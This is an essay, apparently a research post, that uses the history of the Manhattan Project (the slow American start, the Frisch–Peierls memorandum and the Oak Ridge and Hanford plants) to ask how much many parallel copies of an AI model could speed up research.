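# The Manhattan Project and other concentrations of scientific talent: what they show about how fast research can go

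## How research speed is measured, and the physics behind the cases

The Manhattan Project was the American and British programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Full-scale work began in September 1942, and on 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. In *The Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes the project's design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, with little exaggeration, as the greatest gathering of leading scientists on one project up to that time. Germany, the Soviet Union and others also ran nuclear programmes, and after 1945 governments gathered talent again to work on the hydrogen bomb and controlled fusion. Some of these efforts finished quickly, while others took decades or stalled.

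A few hundred outstanding scientists, with thousands of other researchers and a huge workforce behind them, built an atomic bomb in just under three years of full effort. The history of the Manhattan Project and other concentrations of scientific talent bears on how fast thousands of copies of an AI model could do research. A developer can run that many copies at once, all instances of one mind with the same knowledge and habits of thought.

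In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project would then take three months from its launch to Hiroshima, and the first bomb test would come around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission (dividing the actual interval by ten gives about 240). This thought experiment speeds everything up equally, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect real acceleration to be uneven, with the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. Building the bomb took both kinds of work, so how much faster it could have gone depends largely on which kind held it up.

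Speed-up here means the time a result would otherwise have taken, divided by the time it took. A result that would have taken twelve years but took three has a speed-up of four. Historians can find out from archives how long the bomb took, but they can only estimate how long it would have taken with ordinary scientists.

### Serial work, parallel work and the critical path

Adding people speeds up only some kinds of work. Preparing for a baby includes parallel work, which different people can do at the same time. Ten relatives might paint the room, assemble the cot and buy clothes in an afternoon. Pregnancy itself is serial work, in which each step must wait for an earlier one, and it takes nine months however many relatives help. Brooks uses it in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about software projects, as the model of a task that nobody can divide. The longest chain of steps that must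 follow one another is called the critical path, and it sets the shortest time in which a project can finish. In this example the critical path is the pregnancy, so painting the room faster does not make the baby arrive sooner. Brooks also describes tasks that people can divide but must keep consulting each other about. The consulting adds work, so doubling the number of workers cuts the time by less than half.

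If a project would take one team *s* years of serial work and *p* years of parallel work, *N* equal teams that lose no time in consultation would finish it in *s* + *p*/*N* years. The speed-up therefore cannot exceed (*s* + *p*)/*s*. If *s* is 2 and *p* is 8, one team takes ten years, ten teams take 2.8 years, and a hundred teams take 2.08 years. Going from a hundred teams to a thousand saves less than a month, and the speed-up stays below five no matter how many teams are added.

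Where the serial part of research consists of thinking, a faster thinker shortens it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a developer can use computing power to give each AI researcher more serial reasoning instead of adding researchers. Where the serial part consists of waiting for a factory, faster thinking speeds up only the design. A project can sometimes skip a serial step, but doing so has drawbacks. Engineers normally build a small pilot plant, learn from its faults and then design the large one. According to Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's history, the committee overseeing the project decided in November 1942 to skip the pilot stage for three production methods. It went straight from laboratory research to industrial plants, accepting the risk of building very large plants with design faults. A programme that accepts much higher costs to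 finish sooner is called a crash programme.

The Americans also ran competing methods side by side. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) diagrams the prerequisites for a bomb, separating the steps a country had to complete from sets of alternatives in which any one would do. Where there were alternatives, a country could save time by paying to try them all at once, including those that would fail, instead of waiting for one to fail before starting the next.

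Ord also distinguishes insight from grind. Insight is sudden progress by a highly talented person, such as a theoretical breakthrough, while grind is steady progress made with money and less skilled labour. Ord treats them as two ends of a continuum and warns that spending figures understate the importance of insight. All the scientific work took about 8 per cent of the project's money, but no country could have found many more elite scientists between 1939 and 1945 at any price, so talent was a separate constraint from money. Copies of an exceptional mind would loosen that constraint. Whether they would have brought the bomb much sooner depends on how much of the critical path required insight.

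### The physics

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus made of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and uranium has 92. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. More than 99 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which has 143.

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split into two roughly equal pieces, a process called fission. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass appears as energy. Fission also releases new neutrons, usually two, which can split other nuclei. If more than one of them does so on average, the number of fissions grows with every round, producing a chain reaction. According to Ord, a useful amount of energy is more than 10²⁰ times what a single fission releases.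 If the number of fissions doubles each round, it grows by a factor of 10²⁰ in 67 rounds.

A reactor holds a chain reaction at a steady level, while a bomb lets it grow until the material blows itself apart. Natural uranium is hard to use for either, because most of it is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons without keeping the reaction going. A moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, makes a natural-uranium reactor possible by slowing the neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so even the 0.7 per cent in natural uranium can sustain a reaction.

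A bomb needs fissile material in a much purer state, and there are two ways to get it. The first is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 by separating it from uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers have to separate them by their difference in mass, which is only three neutrons. This usually takes many stages that each achieve very little, so the work is mostly grind. The second way is to make plutonium-239, an artificial material that sustains a chain reaction even more readily than uranium-235. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. Plutonium differs chemically from uranium, so chemists can extract it from the reactor's spent fuel. This requires a reactor and a chemical plant that can handle intensely radioactive material.

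The physics also limited the order in which the work could be done. In March 1940 John Dunning's group at Columbia University, working with Alfred Nier of Minnesota, showed that slow neutrons split uranium-235 and not uranium-238. Physicists already knew that a bomb would need fast neutrons. Gosling explains that they could not test whether uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, because nobody had enriched samples. Theorists could calculate ahead while the experimenters waited for material.

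The discovery of fission shows how irregularly insight can come. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy split uranium nuclei in 1934 but thought it had made new, heavier elements. That year the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and persuaded few people. Physicists and chemists missed the explanation for four years, until Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the lighter fragments in Berlin in December 1938. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 without knowing what could drive one. After the news of fission spread, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each saw independently that it might do so, and by Ord's account within about a week of each other.

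More researchers in January 1939 would have saved a few days at most. Far more time could have been saved between 1934 and 1938, but an assumption that nearly everyone shared held up the work, and a thousand copies of Fermi might have shared it too.

### From fission to Hiroshima

Ord counts six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb: about half a year without serious US government involvement, three years of minor government commitment and three of major commitment.

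| Phase | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| No serious involvement | December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission |
| | January 1939 | Niels Bohr brings the news to American physicists |
| | August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb |
| Minor commitment | October 1939 | Roosevelt sets up the Uranium Committee |
| | February 1941 | Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identifies plutonium |
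| | July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible |
| | June 1942 | Roosevelt approves pilot plants and puts the Army in charge of construction |
| Major commitment | September 1942 | General Leslie Groves takes over the project |
| | December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago starts the first reactor |
| | April 1943 | Bomb design begins at Los Alamos |
| | September 1944 | The first large reactor starts up at Hanford, Washington |
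| | February 1945 | Los Alamos receives its first plutonium from Hanford |
| | 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
| | 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

These dates suggest that the first phase lasted closer to ten months than to six. The second and third phases were almost equal in length, although the government spent more than a hundred times as much in the third. Fermi, Szilard and Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, worked in the United States throughout both, so their presence was not enough to produce the later pace. Wellerstein judges that the early research moved at a speed not very different from normal science.

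### Estimating the missing comparison

Even the length of the project depends on the start date chosen. The Nuclear Museum says it produced a bomb in "a little over two years", which roughly fits a count from the opening of Los Alamos. Wellerstein counts three years from 1942, and favours a start late in that year because only then did the United States set out to produce weapons rather than find out whether it could. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of 1945, describes a meeting on 18 December 1941 at which James Conant, one of the government's chief science administrators, announced an all-out effort. Counting from that meeting gives more than three and a half years. Any of these dates can be used to compare the project with an imagined slower one, provided that both start from the same point and with the same knowledge.

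Historians have three substitutes for that slower project. The most obvious is rival programmes, and Ord calls the wartime efforts of the five major powers "something of a natural experiment". It was poorly controlled, because the programmes differed in money, safety from attack and political backing as well as in talent. They were also not independent, since the Americans used British results and Soviet spies copied from both. In early 1942 the German army considered a bomb technically feasible but, Wellerstein writes, declined to pay for one that seemed likely to arrive after the war. A comparison with Germany therefore reflects that decision at least as much as the ability of the scientists.

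Later bomb programmes provide another measure of the Manhattan Project's speed. The Soviet Union had a fission bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. According to Wellerstein, no country has since beaten the project's three years, from 1942 to 1945, although every later country knew from the start that a bomb would work. This is decent evidence that the Manhattan Project was fast, but weaker evidence of why, because the later programmes mostly worked in peacetime, with less money and less urgency.

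The participants' own forecasts are the remaining substitute. Gosling and Wellerstein between them record these:

| Date | Source of the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | No bomb before 1945 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | A bomb in about two years |
| March 1942 | Vannevar Bush, head of US wartime research | Possibly 1944, if the government hurried |
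| June 1942 | Bush and Conant | Weapons by 1944 |
| December 1942 | Bush and Conant | Six bombs by the first half of 1945 |
| August 1944 | Bush | A uranium bomb almost certainly by 1 August 1945; small plutonium bombs perhaps by mid-1945 |

The MAUD Committee forecast that a bomb would take two years, and the project took four, so by that measure there was no speed-up. But the committee and Bush both assumed capable people and a determined government. Measuring a speed-up requires an estimate of how long an average team would need, and none of these forecasts was such an estimate. Of the forecasts made before full-scale work began in September 1942, the academy committee's came closest to the real date, though it gave only an earliest year, and the committee's report still discussed bombs in terms of slow neutrons, which would not have worked.

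The forecasts help show which parts of the work people could predict. In a memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson, Groves still expected the uranium bomb at about 1 August 1945, and its design was simple enough that he saw no need for a full-scale test. The main remaining task was to produce enough uranium-235. The plutonium bomb depended on implosion, squeezing the fissile core inwards with conventional explosives. Groves gave up his earlier hope of success with that bomb by late spring, citing scientific difficulties that his people had not yet solved. The delay was short, and Los Alamos tested the plutonium bomb in mid-July, three weeks before the uranium bomb fell on Hiroshima.

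## The Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the slow American start, 1939–1942

In the summer of 1939 Otto Frisch took a lectureship at the University of Birmingham, where the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant ran the physics department. Rudolf Peierls, a theoretical physicist from Berlin and, like Frisch, a refugee from Nazism, already worked there. That autumn Peierls published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. The formula applied to a pure isotope and fast neutrons. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, recounts that Peierls put no numbers into it because physicists had only rough values for the quantities involved. Around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235. They put their best guesses into the formula and got a critical mass of about 600 grams.

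Frisch and Peierls wrote up the result for the British government in a three-page summary and a seven-page technical appendix. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) estimated that such a bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. The two men also feared that German physicists might have reached the same conclusion, since so much of the research was already in print.

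### The reasoning and its error

Until then, most physicists who thought about a bomb imagined one that used slow neutrons. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) names Niels Bohr as the main figure behind this view. Bohr also believed that the explosion would stop at a few thousand degrees, when the moderator became too hot to slow the neutrons. In May 1939 Joliot-Curie and two colleagues in Paris filed a patent on explosive charges. It contained several sound ideas, but the charges still relied on a moderator, and the patent did not mention enrichment.

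Frisch and Peierls proposed removing the uranium-238 and using no moderator, since fast neutrons can sustain a chain reaction in pure uranium-235. A slow-neutron reaction takes so long that the heat drives the material apart before much of it has split. Fast neutrons release a large amount of energy before the material separates.

The remaining question was how much uranium-235 it would take. Fission produces neutrons throughout the material, but they can escape only through its surface. Doubling the width of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four, so a bigger sphere loses a smaller share of its neutrons. At the critical mass, just enough neutrons stay inside to keep the reaction going.

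Reed gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, more than seventy times the memorandum's estimate of 600 grams. Frisch and Peierls had overestimated how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, which nobody could yet measure. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends their guess as reasonable at the time, and *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the analysis as a whole "fundamentally sound". Frisch and Peierls were also too hopeful about enrichment. They proposed thermal diffusion, which separates isotopes using a temperature difference, but it later proved able to enrich uranium only slightly.

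The low figure probably helped to start the British project. The main objection to a bomb in 1940 was that nobody could separate enough uranium-235. Gosling reports that a single mass spectrometer, the instrument Nier used, would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. Separating a few hundred grams would still have required a large factory, but the correct figure, 46 kilograms, might have looked hopeless to a country already at war.

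The error mattered less to the later American decision. By then the British had raised their estimate to about ten kilograms, and in November 1941 American reviewers gave a range of 2 to 100 kilograms, which includes the modern value. The US government went ahead anyway. In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer's group of theorists at Berkeley concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as estimated six months earlier, but the project continued.

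### The MAUD Committee

Oliphant passed the memorandum to Sir Henry Tizard, who headed the government's committee on the science of air warfare. Tizard asked George Thomson, a physicist at Imperial College London, to form a group to study it. Its members included James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, so Thomson brought them in as consultants.

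The group took its code name, MAUD, from a misunderstood telegram. Bohr had sent it to Frisch from occupied Denmark, with a message for "Maud Ray Kent". The British suspected that the name was a hidden reference to atomic research, but it referred to a former governess of Bohr's children.

The MAUD Committee spent over a year checking what Frisch and Peierls had sketched in days. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), it studied enrichment methods, reactor design, the properties of uranium-235 and the theory of the bomb. In its July 1941 report, the committee dropped thermal diffusion in favour of gaseous diffusion, which repeatedly pumps uranium gas through a porous barrier, and concluded that existing aircraft could carry the bomb.

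The committee also dismissed two methods that the Americans later used to make bombs, plutonium production and electromagnetic separation. Smyth explains that the British set plutonium aside to concentrate their limited manpower on uranium-235. With more physicists, they could have pursued both uranium-235 and plutonium.

In spite of these misjudgements the report was very influential. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes this to its specific plans for a bomb and to the standing of its authors with Bush, Conant and Roosevelt. (British discussions of the report probably also gave Soviet intelligence its first word of the bomb.)

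### The Uranium Committee

Physicists in the United States approached their government earlier than the refugees in Britain approached theirs. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for Fermi to meet Navy officials, who asked only to be kept informed. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, then went to Einstein, whose name would carry more weight. Einstein signed the letter to Roosevelt in August, but Alexander Sachs, who was to deliver it, could not see the president for more than two months. The Department of Energy attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe.

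Roosevelt quickly set up the Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. It first met on 21 October 1939. On 1 November the committee mentioned an atomic bomb as a possibility and recommended that the government buy four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments.

Little came of this over the following year, by Smyth's account. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 in February 1940. The committee met on 28 April with Fermi, Szilard and Wigner present, but made no definite recommendation because Columbia was still measuring how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. The result was available by 15 May and was favourable. In June a group of scientific advisers proposed about $140,000 of further work. Columbia signed a contract for $40,000 in November, fifteen months after Einstein's letter. Before that, the experimenters had spent about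 $3,200 of the original $6,000 on graphite and cadmium.

The measurement had delayed the work by less than three weeks, while the money took almost six months more. Part of that time was taken up by a reorganisation in June 1940, when Roosevelt put the Uranium Committee under Bush's new National Defense Research Committee. Many of the scientists could do little about the delay, because Bush kept foreign-born scientists off the Uranium Committee for security reasons. This excluded Fermi, Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller, although one member, Gregory Breit, often consulted Wigner and Teller informally.

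Smyth counts sixteen projects approved by November 1941, worth about $300,000 in total. By that month the government's main radar laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had an approved budget of several million dollars. Ord puts American spending on the bomb up to late 1942 at $15 million. Nearly all of that must therefore have come after the government decided to expand the work, so it was not the budget of Briggs's committee. Wellerstein assigns the same sum to 1939–1941, which is hard to reconcile with Smyth's figure.

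Historians differ on how completely the Americans missed the fast-neutron idea. Ord writes that they did not consider a fast-neutron uranium-235 bomb for two years, until the British told them. Gosling writes that physicists knew by March 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons. Both accounts can be right if individual physicists knew the principle but nobody in the programme used it to calculate how large a lump of pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Fermi, who was busy with the reactor experiments, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939.

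The official reviews support Ord on the programme as a whole. Arthur Compton, a Nobel prize-winning physicist at Chicago, chaired the National Academy of Sciences committee, and Lawrence was a member. In May 1941 the committee considered only slow-neutron bombs, which Popp and colleagues call "a strange oversight", since American scientists had been privy to MAUD meetings. Lawrence raised the idea of a fast-neutron bomb in the second review, in July, while discussing plutonium.

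The Americans had plenty of able scientists. In early 1941 Karl Compton, Arthur's brother and a senior figure in radar research, complained to Bush that Briggs was too slow and that the British were ahead, even though he thought they had fewer and less able scientists. If he was even partly right, the British were ahead because they had asked a better question and had a committee that followed it up.

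### The report in the safe

According to the Nuclear Museum, Oliphant sent the MAUD findings to the Uranium Committee around March 1941, but the Americans did not act. In August he flew to the United States on radar business, and Thomson asked him to find out why. Oliphant discovered that Briggs, whom he thought "inarticulate and unimpressive", had locked the papers in a safe without showing them to his committee. Instead of going home, he then went to see his friend Lawrence in Berkeley (Holden, 2018). In September Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Conant met in Chicago and agreed that the government should push the work harder.

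Judging by the dates, Briggs was probably less of an obstacle than this story makes him seem. Bush and Conant, the two men who could change the programme, received a draft of the MAUD report through their London office in July, before Oliphant arrived. Briggs's caution delayed them by about four months. It did more harm to the scientists on his committee, who could have started checking the British calculations in the spring.

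In Wellerstein's account, Bush and Conant also had doubts, because they knew very well how difficult enrichment was and questioned whether a bomb justified using so many scientists when the coming war would need them elsewhere. Bush had wanted evidence that uranium research would produce results in time. The academy's first two reviews gave him none, but the British had a definite design and a date.

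Bush then moved fast. On 9 October 1941 he described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but to go no further without permission. The academy's third review arrived on 6 November. The reviewers had not seen the British report, so their agreement with its basic conclusions was independent support. They estimated that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50–100 million. On 6 December, the day before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Conant told the uranium scientists of the proposed all-out effort, and on 18 December they gave Lawrence $400,000 for electromagnetic separation. Roosevelt returned the third review in January with a handwritten approval, advising Bush to "keep this in your own safe".

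Even then, full-scale work was eight months away. In May 1942 Bush's advisers compared four ways of making fissile material, could not tell which was best, and recommended pursuing all of them at once. The Army took over construction that summer under Colonel James Marshall. He postponed buying a production site in Tennessee pending further study, while the scientists pressed him to go ahead. Groves replaced him as head of the project on 17 September and moved to acquire the site within two days.

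### Where the time went

Forty-four months passed between the arrival of the news of fission in America and Groves's appointment. A rough division by main cause looks like this:

| Period | Length | Main obstacle to an American bomb programme |
|---|---|---|
| January 1939 to March 1940 | 14 months | Apparently nobody had worked out the fast-neutron uranium-235 bomb |
| March 1940 to July 1941 | 16 months | The British were checking the idea, and American leaders had not taken it in |
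| July to December 1941 | 5 months | Bush was gathering support and waiting for reviews |
| December 1941 to September 1942 | 9 months | Officials were choosing methods and handing construction to the Army |

The missing idea accounts for about a third of the time. More theorists might have found it sooner, but Peierls had the right formula for several months before Frisch's question led him to put numbers into it. Extra copies of Peierls would have had the same formula and perhaps the same reason for leaving the numbers out. Ord's survey suggests that the idea was neither obvious nor especially rare. Only the British and Soviet teams definitely saw the need for fast neutrons, and Popp and colleagues find that the Germans never reached an equivalent understanding.

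The second period is harder to attribute to a single cause. The British needed some of those sixteen months for research, which a larger team could have shortened. But by the autumn of 1940 the Americans were in contact with the people who already had the answer. After July 1941 the delay was mostly due to persuasion and administration. Research continued in the meantime, but a few hundred more physicists would not have sped up Roosevelt's reply.

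Popp, de Klerk and Reed argue that the preliminary work of mid-1939 to mid-1942 could have taken much less than three years. Small groups did most of it on their own initiative, so the time it took shows little about how long a well-funded and well-organised programme would have needed. As evidence, they cite the memorandum, which apparently took a few days.

That is good evidence about the theory but much weaker evidence about the experiments. Seaborg's group began looking for plutonium in the summer of 1940. The group had to make the element in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and had 0.3 micrograms by late March 1941. It did not confirm that plutonium-239 splits more readily than uranium-235 until late May.

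Their argument is stronger for the reactor. The Uranium Committee recommended fifty tons of uranium oxide in November 1939, yet Fermi's last experimental pile at Columbia, in early 1942, contained about four tons. Ordering large amounts in 1940 would surely have brought the first reactor forward, though perhaps not by two years. In the autumn of 1942, when money was plentiful, uranium and graphite were still scarce enough to delay Fermi's reactor in Chicago.

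If Bush had read the memorandum in March 1940, believed it, and then taken the same fourteen months that separated the MAUD draft from Groves's appointment, full-scale work would have started in May 1941, sixteen months early. Better communication alone probably could not have saved much more time than that, because in May 1941 the United States was still at peace and the case for plutonium was only just complete.

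Wellerstein thinks that a somewhat more bureaucratic process, with more officials involved, could also easily have delayed the project or prevented it. Bush took the question straight to Roosevelt, who approved a huge programme, apparently without consulting anyone outside a very small circle. Secrecy had kept the British findings from Briggs's own committee, but at this stage it also kept out people who might have objected.

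## Oak Ridge and Hanford: the factories that made the fuel

When Groves took over in September 1942, laboratories had made only minute specks of fissile material. Producing enough of it for a few bombs took roughly four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money and labour, by Wellerstein's estimate. The American programme spent about $1.83 billion up to August 1945, equal to nine days of the country's war spending. Ord divides the cost as follows:

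| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Everything at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 60% |
| – enrichment by gaseous diffusion (K-25) | 26% |
| – enrichment by electromagnets (Y-12) | 24% |
| – enrichment by thermal diffusion (S-50) | 1% |
| – trial reactor and plutonium extraction (X-10) | 1% |
| – rest of the site | 8% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 20% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
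| Research and development | 4% |
| Bombers and crew training | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 1% |

Wellerstein estimates that Oak Ridge accounted for 63 per cent of the project's cost and Hanford for 21 per cent. These shares are apparently so high because he leaves out the cost of the bombers. About two-thirds of the money was spent on building the plants and one-third on running them. At K-25, construction made up 89 per cent of the cost.

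Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, almost one in every thousand Americans. Working conditions were bad and people left quickly, so about 500,000 worked on the project at one time or another. Nobody counted the scientists, but Ord cites an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate of 6,000 to 10,000, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. That would put 2,000 to 5,000 scientists there, but Wellerstein reports that the laboratory had just over 2,500 people of all kinds at the end of the war, so the lower figures are more plausible. Even 10,000 scientists would be only 2 per cent of everyone who took part.

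### Why Groves built several plants at once

The factories were hard to plan because nobody knew how much fissile material a bomb needed or which method would produce it soonest. In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate of the amount was, expecting an answer of 25 or 50 per cent. They told him it was correct within a factor of ten. Groves later compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anything between ten and a thousand guests (Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

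In the spring of 1942, Conant told Bush that five methods of making the fuel looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might put one of them six months or a year behind another. Anyone who dropped some of them early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves took the same view. If one method was good and another promising, he wanted to build plants for both, because construction took time and time mattered more than money.

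By the end of 1942 three methods of making bomb fuel remained. In the electromagnetic method, which Lawrence developed at Berkeley, magnets bend a stream of electrically charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones follow a slightly different path. Gaseous diffusion, the MAUD Committee's choice, needed thousands of stages, each with its own porous barrier. The third method was to make plutonium in reactors. On 28 December Roosevelt approved $500 million for all three.

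### Building before the research was finished

Groves started the factories before the scientists had finished designing them. In January 1943 he told the Y-12 contractors that the first "racetrack", an oval of 96 separating tanks, must be running by 1 July. Workers broke ground on 18 February, a month before the engineers settled the design. According to Gosling, the designers soon could not produce blueprints as fast as the builders needed them. More engineers, or copies of good ones, would have helped with the blueprints but could have done less about the shortages of skilled workers, electronic tubes and copper. The Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead of copper in the magnet coils.

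The first racetrack started in the autumn and failed. Tanks leaked, welds broke, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut it down on 15 December. The second did little better in January, though by the end of February it had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12 per cent. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Gosling blames the decision to skip the pilot plant. It would probably have revealed the dirty oil and bad welds, but building it would also have taken months, so skipping it may have caused little net delay.

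The Department of Energy's *Gaseous Diffusion* says construction of K-25 began in June 1943, before anyone had found a suitable material for its barrier. The barrier needed millions of microscopic holes and had to survive a gas that attacked equipment and clogged the pores. Columbia University and the companies Kellex and Union Carbide all worked on the problem, and the plant was one-third complete before they solved it, according to Voices of the Manhattan Project's *K-25*. They settled on nickel in 1944, and K-25 started production in January 1945.

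The barrier's long development delayed the plant less than one might expect, because construction and barrier research went on at the same time. Even a perfect barrier in June 1943 could not have been used until workers had finished a building half a mile long and the world's largest steam power station.

### The plutonium route

On 1 December 1942 Groves instructed the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plutonium plants. The next day Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, at a power of half a watt. DuPont had warned that it could mass-produce plutonium by 1945 at best, and that even this was unlikely.

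The Chicago reactor still affected the design. In October Groves had given the Chicago laboratory a week to choose a type of production reactor, saying that even a wrong decision was better than none. Arthur Compton chose a helium-cooled design. Fermi then found that the chain reaction multiplied neutrons better than anyone had expected, which left enough margin to cool the reactor with water, even though water absorbs some neutrons. By then DuPont's engineers doubted they could get compressors for the helium in time or make the shell airtight, and in late February 1943 the company adopted the water-cooled design. The helium design had lasted less than five months, but choosing it had kept people working.

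Each production reactor at Hanford needed 200 tons of uranium, 1,200 tons of graphite and 75,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. The chemists had to scale up their laboratory method for extracting plutonium about a billion times. DuPont built a smaller reactor and chemical plant at Oak Ridge to learn from, but designed Hanford without waiting for the results.

Sources give different dates for the start of construction at Hanford. The Spokesman-Review gives March 1943 for the site as a whole. For B Reactor, the first reactor, the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* gives 7 June, while the Hanford Site's *B Reactor* gives October. These dates may refer to different stages of the work.

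B Reactor started up on the night of 26 September 1944. Within two days its power had fallen to zero. Fermi and his colleagues worked through the night and identified the cause as xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure* describes how the physicist John Wheeler had warned that something like this might happen, and how the DuPont engineer George Graves had insisted on spare tubes for extra fuel. Some of the scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. The operators used the spare tubes to raise the power enough to overcome the xenon.

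The diagnosis took about a night. The operators removed the first irradiated uranium almost three months later, on Christmas Day, though part of that time was the ordinary wait for plutonium to form. Wheeler's foresight helped only because an engineer had included the spare tubes. Without them, the delay could have been much longer. Gosling notes that radiation would make many parts of a working reactor impossible to maintain, so DuPont might have had to build another one.

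Side by side, the two routes to fissile material looked like this:

| Date | Uranium-235 | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | | Chicago Pile-1 runs |
| February 1943 | Y-12 breaks ground | DuPont chooses water cooling |
| June 1943 | K-25 construction begins without a barrier | Work on B Reactor begins, by the earlier date |
| April 1944 | First four Y-12 racetracks run together | |
| September 1944 | | B Reactor starts, then shuts down |
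| December 1944 | | First irradiated uranium leaves B Reactor |
| January 1945 | K-25 starts production | |
| 2 February 1945 | | First Hanford plutonium reaches Los Alamos |
| April 1945 | K-25 proves it can make the planned amount | |

Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium exactly 26 months after Chicago Pile-1 ran. Choosing the reactor design took about three of those months, building the reactor took nineteen, and making and extracting the first plutonium took four. A perfect reactor designer in December 1942 could have saved most of the three months spent choosing a design. Better drawings might also have sped up construction, but the reactor would still have needed concrete and graphite, and the uranium would still have had to spend time in it.

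### Linking the uranium plants

By the spring of 1944 the uranium route was in serious trouble. Y-12 was producing too little, and K-25 had no satisfactory barrier. Help came from thermal diffusion, a process the project had rejected. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the US Navy, was using it to enrich uranium slightly. Bush and Conant had looked at his research in 1942 and concluded that it would take too long to contribute much. In early 1943, reviewers judged it no replacement for gaseous diffusion.

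Oppenheimer suggested in a letter that thermal diffusion be used only for the first step of enrichment, with Y-12 doing the rest. Gosling dates the letter to late April 1944, while Lenfle dates it to June. Groves was not up to date on Abelson's work for the Navy, partly because Roosevelt had ordered the Navy kept out of the project. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with 2,142 separating columns; Abelson's plant had 100. The new plant took its steam from K-25's power station.

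Engineers eventually ran the plants in series. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72 to 0.86 per cent, gaseous diffusion raised it to 23 per cent, and Y-12 raised it to an average of 84 per cent. This worked because each plant produced uranium that the next could use as its raw material. In Lenfle's view, combining the processes very probably saved the uranium route. S-50, the thermal diffusion plant, increased the share of uranium-235 by only about a fifth, but it cost just 1 per cent of the project's money.

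In the late summer of 1943, Groves reduced K-25's target to about 50 per cent enrichment so that it could feed Y-12. Only thermal diffusion was left out of this plan until 1944. Lenfle therefore oversimplifies slightly in describing the project as a pure competition between methods until mid-1944, when its leaders realised that they could combine them.

Oppenheimer's suggestion required no new physics, and someone could have made it at the review in early 1943, about fifteen months earlier. This is one of the clearest cases in which more thought might have saved time. But it would have saved much less than fifteen months, because Y-12 could not use the material before 1944 and the power station was not ready either.

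### What the parallel approach cost and bought

In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied parallel development, the practice of pursuing several approaches to the same problem at once. The bomb was a leading example. They concluded that the value of adding another approach falls rapidly after three or four. The Manhattan Project was roughly within that limit.

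In hindsight, the project hardly needed both of its routes to a bomb. The uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb and was ready about three weeks later, and its plants produced fewer weapons. Relying on either route alone would have delayed the first bomb by at most about three weeks, and dropping the other would have freed workers for the one that remained.

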